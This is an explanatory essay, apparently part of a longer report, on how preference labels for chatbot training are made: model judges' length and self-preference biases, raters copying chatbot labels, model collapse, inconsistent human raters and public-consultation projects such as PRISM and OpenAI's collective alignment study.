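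**Length preference** is the best-studied difference between human and model judgments. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had paid annotators compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The annotators spent 12 minutes on each pair and earned an average of $25 an hour. Ten of the 12 language models given the same pairs picked the longer response more often than people did. How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. Suppose people pick the longer response 60% of the time and a chatbot does so 65% of the time. If raters copied 35% of their labels from that chatbot, the share favoring longer responses would rise only to about 62%, so people's own preference for length would affect the labels far more than the copying.

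In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the models' rankings on one dataset. But longer medical answers may also be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness. All five models tested usually preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one, but they differed on padding. Most favored longer responses overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones.

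The newest models may no longer favor padded answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Padding the better answer made all five less likely to choose it. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024. However, the researchers told the models to ignore length and order. A rater who pastes two responses into a chatbot and asks which is better probably won't give that instruction.

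Models also tend to favor **their own style**. Mikhailov and colleagues found that models favored responses from their own family in nine of 12 cases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. This could distort a comparison between two companies' chatbots, but it should matter less when both responses come from the same chatbot, as they often do in training.

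Other differences depend on the task. In the same paper, Reddit users liked responses that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored them. In *DSArena* (2026), where people and models compared reports by AI data analysts, people's choices depended more on visual clarity and models' choices more on statistical justification. Replacing the human voters with models would have changed the ranking of the analysts.

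The largest gap between human and model judgments comes from short stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven readers chose between stories by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, and DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't. R1 got 42.9% of their votes, but a panel of language models scored its story higher in 95% of the pairs. If raters had copied 35% of their labels from that panel, R1 would have won with 61%, and copying about 14% would have been enough to put it ahead. With only seven readers, the true human preference could be on either side of 50%. Even so, the panel nearly always preferred R1 where the readers were divided, although the researchers had chosen the panel's models and prompts for their agreement with human ratings of other stories.

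#### Would it help if raters used different chatbots?

Different chatbots make some of the same mistakes, so it would help only partly if raters copied from several chatbots instead of one. Lukassen and colleagues compared the 2026 language models with a newer kind of model that returns only a probability for each option. Misleading cues changed the verdicts of both kinds on largely the same questions. Some answers rewritten in an emotional tone misled nearly every language model, while others misled almost none.

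Mikhailov and colleagues combined the models' choices by majority vote. The best five models matched people's choices 64% of the time on average, and a majority vote among them matched 68%, so some of their mistakes cancelled out. But the best single model matched people's choices as often as the vote did.

### Do copied labels cause model collapse?

Model collapse is a decline that can occur when language models learn from text written by earlier language models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a series of small models, each on text from the one before. Each model missed some of the rarer things in its training text, and the later ones produced repetitive nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models did not collapse if the researchers kept the original human text and added the generated text to it.

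This result does not apply directly to preference labels. In Shumailov's experiment, the model learned to imitate the generated text word for word, so anything missing from the text was lost to the next generation. A label copied from a chatbot records only which of two responses was preferred, and those responses are usually machine-written even when the rater is honest. Copying changes which of them the training favors, and the harm depends on how the chatbot's choices differ from people's.

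Developers also train models on model judgments deliberately, sometimes with good results. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model judge its own responses over several rounds of training. It kept improving on AlpacaEval 2, though its responses also became much longer. A language model scores that test, so the gains don't prove that people would have liked the responses better, but they do show that a model can learn from machine-made labels without its performance collapsing.

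Preference training can still make a chatbot less varied. In the earlier example, a 60% preference for A among careful raters led the chatbot to choose A over B 98% of the time. The training itself causes this narrowing, but labels copied from a chatbot with the majority's taste would make it worse. People who preferred B would then hardly ever get the kind of answer they wanted.

The research on model collapse is more relevant when raters write text that the chatbot learns to imitate, such as an example answer or a corrected response. A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's text for these tasks adds machine-written text directly to the training data. The effect would still depend on how much human writing remained in the data and whether the developer filtered out poor examples.

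## Do ratings made with a language model's help still count as human input?

A label that a rater copies from a language model can be a good judgment without being evidence of what anyone thinks. That may not matter to a developer that asked people for ratings only to improve its chatbot, but it does matter to one that also says people helped decide how the chatbot behaves.

### The case for caring only about quality

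Reward model training uses only the label, not how the rater arrived at it. If a chatbot picks the better of two responses more reliably than a tired rater with ten minutes per task, copying its choices improves the labels, and presumably any chatbot trained on them.

Early evidence for this view came from classification tasks. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT and MTurk workers at tasks such as sorting tweets and news articles by topic. Judged against the labels of trained research assistants, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and it cost less than a third of a cent per label. In 2024, Zeyu He and colleagues made the comparison fairer to the workers by combining many people's labels for each passage of a scientific article. GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time and the best combination of workers 81.5%. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers'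 raised accuracy to as much as 87.5%, so the workers still knew things the model didn't. Today's models are much stronger than both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were in these studies.

There is often no answer key for comparing chatbot responses. The best model's answers in Mikhailov and colleagues' test differed from people's about a third of the time, but those answers weren't necessarily wrong.

Developers also train on model judgments openly. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model uses written principles to pick the less harmful of two responses, and its choices replace human labels about harm. It's fair to ask why developers should accept a model's choice when they request it but treat it as worthless when a rater does.

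### The case for requiring a person's own judgment

The other side answers that a rater's label is recorded as one person's view, much like a vote, and a vote that somebody else cast isn't valid even if it went to the better candidate. Copying a chatbot's answers also replaces many people's different views with the chatbot's. This gives the company that trained the chatbot hidden influence, because its choices about how the chatbot should behave are recorded as the opinions of hundreds of raters.

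People differ a great deal in the values they favor. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers asked nationally representative samples in five countries to choose between chatbot responses that expressed different values. The responses leaned toward either tradition or secular reasoning, and put either security or self-expression first. In every country, a substantial share of people favored each of the four combinations. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' scores were secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of people's scores.

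This experiment measured what models write, not which response they would pick for a rater. The models could express the other values when prompted to give diverse answers, but a rater who pastes in two responses and asks which is better probably gets the chatbot's default view. If enough raters do this with the same chatbot, they can reverse a narrow majority.

### A question of fact and a question of values

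Suppose a rater asks a chatbot about the answer in Google's guidelines that misdated *Moonwalker*, learns the right year and marks the answer down. The label is correct, and on a question like this it should be judged by its quality, whether the rater already knew the date or looked it up. The main risk is that if the chatbot had the date wrong, every rater who asked it would make the same mistake.

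Questions about values are different because a chatbot can argue well for opposing answers, but its choice doesn't reveal how many people want each one. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its models should respond to contested prompts, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria those people rated and wrote. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

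Even a developer who cares only about quality would need to ask real people, because a model's predictions of how people would split have to be checked against their actual answers. A good enough model might predict the split correctly, which could save the developer a lot of money. But the test would be worthless if the people copied their answers from a similar model.

Researchers who collect written answers online make a similar distinction. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when it is acceptable for workers to use a language model. Of the 120 who answered, 14 said never, and 61 described situations where some help would be fine, most often polishing the language. Ten mentioned factual or non-subjective tasks. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend restricting language models when a study measures attitudes or personal experience, and allowing controlled use when it asks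 for facts.

Many rating tasks involve both checking facts and making a judgment call. A rater comparing two answers on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy might need to look up the results of pilot schemes and then decide whether the answer should take a side. A language model's help with the facts could improve that decision, or it could steer the rater toward a particular one.

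### Help that everyone knows about

Much of the dispute goes away if the developer knows how each label was made. A label openly made by a machine misleads nobody, and the developer can give it less weight, exclude it when measuring public opinion, or replace it when a better model comes along. When a rater discloses a model's help, a person still makes the decision, and the developer can study the help the rater received. The developer can do none of this if a rater copies a model's answer without saying so.

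It's less clear whether a rating counts as human input when the rater asks a chatbot for arguments, thinks them over and then agrees with it. People often form opinions with help from friends and newspapers, and those opinions are still their own. But the rater might have agreed just as readily if the chatbot had recommended the other response.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions from a language model affect people on a task with several reasonable answers. They recruited 410 people through Prolific to tag quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw tags that GPT-4 or the open model Llama 3.1 had chosen, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. Five people tagged each quote under each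 condition.

People took the suggestions so often that the distribution of tags changed significantly. They found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew AI had made them. The suggestions also made them more confident in their answers but didn't save time. On the New York quotes, people without suggestions took 54 seconds per quote, while the other groups averaged 66 to 91 seconds, partly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

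A vendor that checked raters with gold questions might not have noticed the effect of the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in similar questions, easy ones on which nearly everyone in an earlier test had agreed. About 12% of answers to these were wrong, with no significant difference between people who had suggestions and people who didn't. The suggestions changed how people handled debatable quotes, which easy questions can't detect.

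Labels made this way also inflate the score of the model that made the suggestions when they are used to test it. Suppose a model and unassisted people agree on 60% of tags. If people who see the model's suggestions accept a quarter of those they would otherwise have rejected, agreement rises to 70%, even though the model hasn't improved. Schroeder and colleagues found that models scored significantly higher when the researchers used assisted labels as the answer key.

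#### Judging first, then seeing the AI's comparison

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a form of help that should influence raters less. They wanted to train AI agents, which send messages and take other actions for a user, to respect people's sense of privacy. They recruited 599 people through Prolific to judge 1,350 pairs of agent responses. For each response, raters marked whether it leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. They then chose the better response in each pair and explained why.

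The rater saw an AI-generated comparison only after submitting all this, and could then revise every answer. The comparison summarised the information in each response and listed what appeared in only one of them, without any assessment of whether it was private or relevant. For example, if two draft emails rescheduled a meeting and only one mentioned that the user was seeing a cardiologist, the comparison would show that difference, and the rater would decide whether the mention was a leak.

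With this order, the rater has to form a view before getting help, and the developer can compare the answers from before and after to measure how much the help changed them. A rater who missed the cardiologist can also fix the oversight, which makes the label a better record of what that person thinks.

The comparison could still steer raters by drawing their attention to certain details. This seems most likely for the question about omissions. Raters didn't see the emails and stored memories that the agent had worked from, so they mostly judged whether a response was missing something by looking at what the other response included, which is exactly what the comparison listed. Showing the help late also can't stop raters from asking their own chatbot before they give their first answer.

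Language models had a larger influence before any rater was involved. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if three models all flagged at least one of the responses as leaking and most of them agreed on which was better. People therefore never judged pairs where the models flagged no leak. Two raters preferred the same response 78% of the time, and this selection may have raised the figure by removing close calls. Tamber and colleagues describe the procedure, so anyone using the data can take it into account.

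The two experiments used different tasks and gave help that differed in both timing and content, so they can't show whether delaying the help or leaving out a recommendation protects a rater's independence. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to see a comparison before or after their first answer, with or without a recommendation.

### Raters who have no settled opinion

Requiring a person's own judgment assumes that the person has one. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people answered almost at random when asked the same survey question on different occasions. He concluded that they had no real opinion and had picked an answer because they were asked. Psychologists have since found that people often make up a preference on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind.

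Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same is true of many preference labels, especially on questions of value. They looked for contradictions in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. For PRISM, 1,500 people from around the world talked to language models and rated the responses. For PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

Some raters gave very different scores to the same or nearly the same text. One PRISM participant said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions, got the same friendly reply, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In PluriHarms, one person gave a rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

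In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (20%) got scores at least 15 points apart from the same person. In PluriHarms, the figure was 240 of 673 (36%), but that includes pairs in which the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction expected from the researchers' classification, and leaving those out lowers the rate to 20%. The cleanest evidence comes from three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words, where 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

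Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave identical responses clearly different scores. They attributed 25 of these to the participant having no opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot, which required some guesswork about what people were thinking. PRISM participants rated responses on a slider that showed no numbers, and they saw each response next to others, so the same "Hi there!" could have scored higher beside a worse greeting than beside a better one.

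#### Does removing inconsistent raters remove sincere ones?

The researchers' most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency and compared majority votes from the more consistent half with those from all raters. For each group, they repeatedly drew five people and counted any score above 50 as a vote for "harmful".

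The size of the effect is uncertain. An appendix lists 17 changed prompts, which would be 18.6% of about 91, but PluriHarms contains 150 prompts, and 17 would be 11% of those. Using only the less consistent half changed 11 prompts, so some of the effect may come from drawing on a smaller group. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how much.

Whether the filter removes sincere people depends on how it defines inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't use repeated questions for this. They sorted the prompts into themes and calculated, for each rater and theme,

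$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes little difference to the scores.

But prompts on the same theme can deserve very different scores. One PluriHarms prompt was about where the chief executive of Goldman Sachs went to college, and another was about what personal details a middle school records about its pupils. Both could count as questions about privacy. A rater who gives the first a 5 and the second a 90 is making a sensible distinction, but looks less consistent than one who dislikes any question about other people and scores them 80 and 85. The filter can therefore favor people who judge by topic over people who judge each case on its details.

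Filtering out less consistent raters also raises the average harm rating, because the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that unstable judgments are too permissive. It could also mean that people who look at the details find more of the prompts harmless, in which case the filter would exclude sincere raters who are more tolerant. The researchers found no distinct cluster of bad raters, and traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency. They say it's still unknown whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

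Liu and colleagues propose asking some questions twice, which would be a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. A developer could also let raters say they have no preference. Survey researchers have long known that offering a "don't know" option can change results a lot.

Human labels don't always reflect considered views, and people who defend human input shouldn't claim that they do. Labels copied from a language model still aren't a good substitute, because their errors are less likely to cancel out. Raters without a firm view are presumably also the easiest for a chatbot to sway.

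### Projects that consult the public

Some projects collect ratings to learn what the public wants. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its written rules for its models, that it is investing in projects like its collective alignment study to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". A claim like that needs better evidence about the raters than a claim that a chatbot has improved. The table compares three projects, using their main published descriptions.

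| Project | Who took part | Pay | Amount of work | Checks on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 2023 | 1,500 people on Prolific, living in 38 countries | £9 an hour | 70 minutes on average | Warning not to use language models; researchers read 100 texts |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 people in five countries, through a labelling platform | $28 to $90 an hour | Median of 67 comparisons | Training, attention tests, human audits of explanations |
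| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Not given | 5 to 20 prompts | Not given |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the most open about the risk that participants will copy from a language model. The researchers told participants that the research needed their own words and that they wouldn't be paid if they used a model, but did nothing technical to prevent it. Afterwards, one of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen texts and judged that none came from a model. If that researcher could recognise every machine-written text, finding none in 100 would make a rate above about 3% unlikely. But people often fail to recognise such texts, and the check covered only what participants wrote, not how they scored responses.

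Copying the scores would have saved participants little time, since the responses averaged only 89 words. They earned about £10.50 per session on average, which gave them some reason to finish quickly but little reason to set up anything elaborate.

Raters for Community Alignment, the dataset that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, earned much more, at rates that depended on their education and country. They also explained their choices for 44% of the comparisons, and the auditors could examine those explanations. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so users of the data can see how opinion divided instead of getting a single label. Higher pay doesn't rule out copying, however, and in any of these projects a rater's country could be recorded wrongly if the rater used a rented account.

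The study described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave participants a demanding task. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria and could add their own. They had to read English but could write in their native language. Neither *Collective alignment* nor the *CoVal* post mentions pay, time per task or checks for chatbot use. OpenAI may well have run such checks, but readers can't judge from these two accounts how likely it is that participants answered for themselves.

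#### Where models enter even if raters don't use them

Language models also affect public input because they usually write the responses people choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers generated sets of four responses to a prompt in the usual way. In 60% to 80% of the sets, no response leaned toward traditional or survival values, so people who held those values had nothing to choose that reflected them.

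The researchers made the responses more varied by asking one model to write four at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. They used this method for most of the responses in Community Alignment. OpenAI similarly generated three responses to represent different opinions and added one from GPT-4o.

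Models can also alter people's input after they give it. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or too subjective to apply. They then used models, with human review, to merge the rest into a core list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For the question about polygyny, the core list dropped both the request for Islamic context and the request to stick to economics. They acknowledge that the core lists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what people wrote. They also published the fuller lists, so others can see what the models left out.

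OpenAI compared participants' views with its Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed more about political and sexual content. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The 80% therefore measures agreement with this model's interpretation of the Spec, and a different model might interpret it differently.

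OpenAI then used a researcher and an automated process to turn some of the disagreements into proposed changes. Its staff adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant. Without asking, it couldn't have confirmed that it had understood them, even if all of them had ranked the responses without a chatbot's help.
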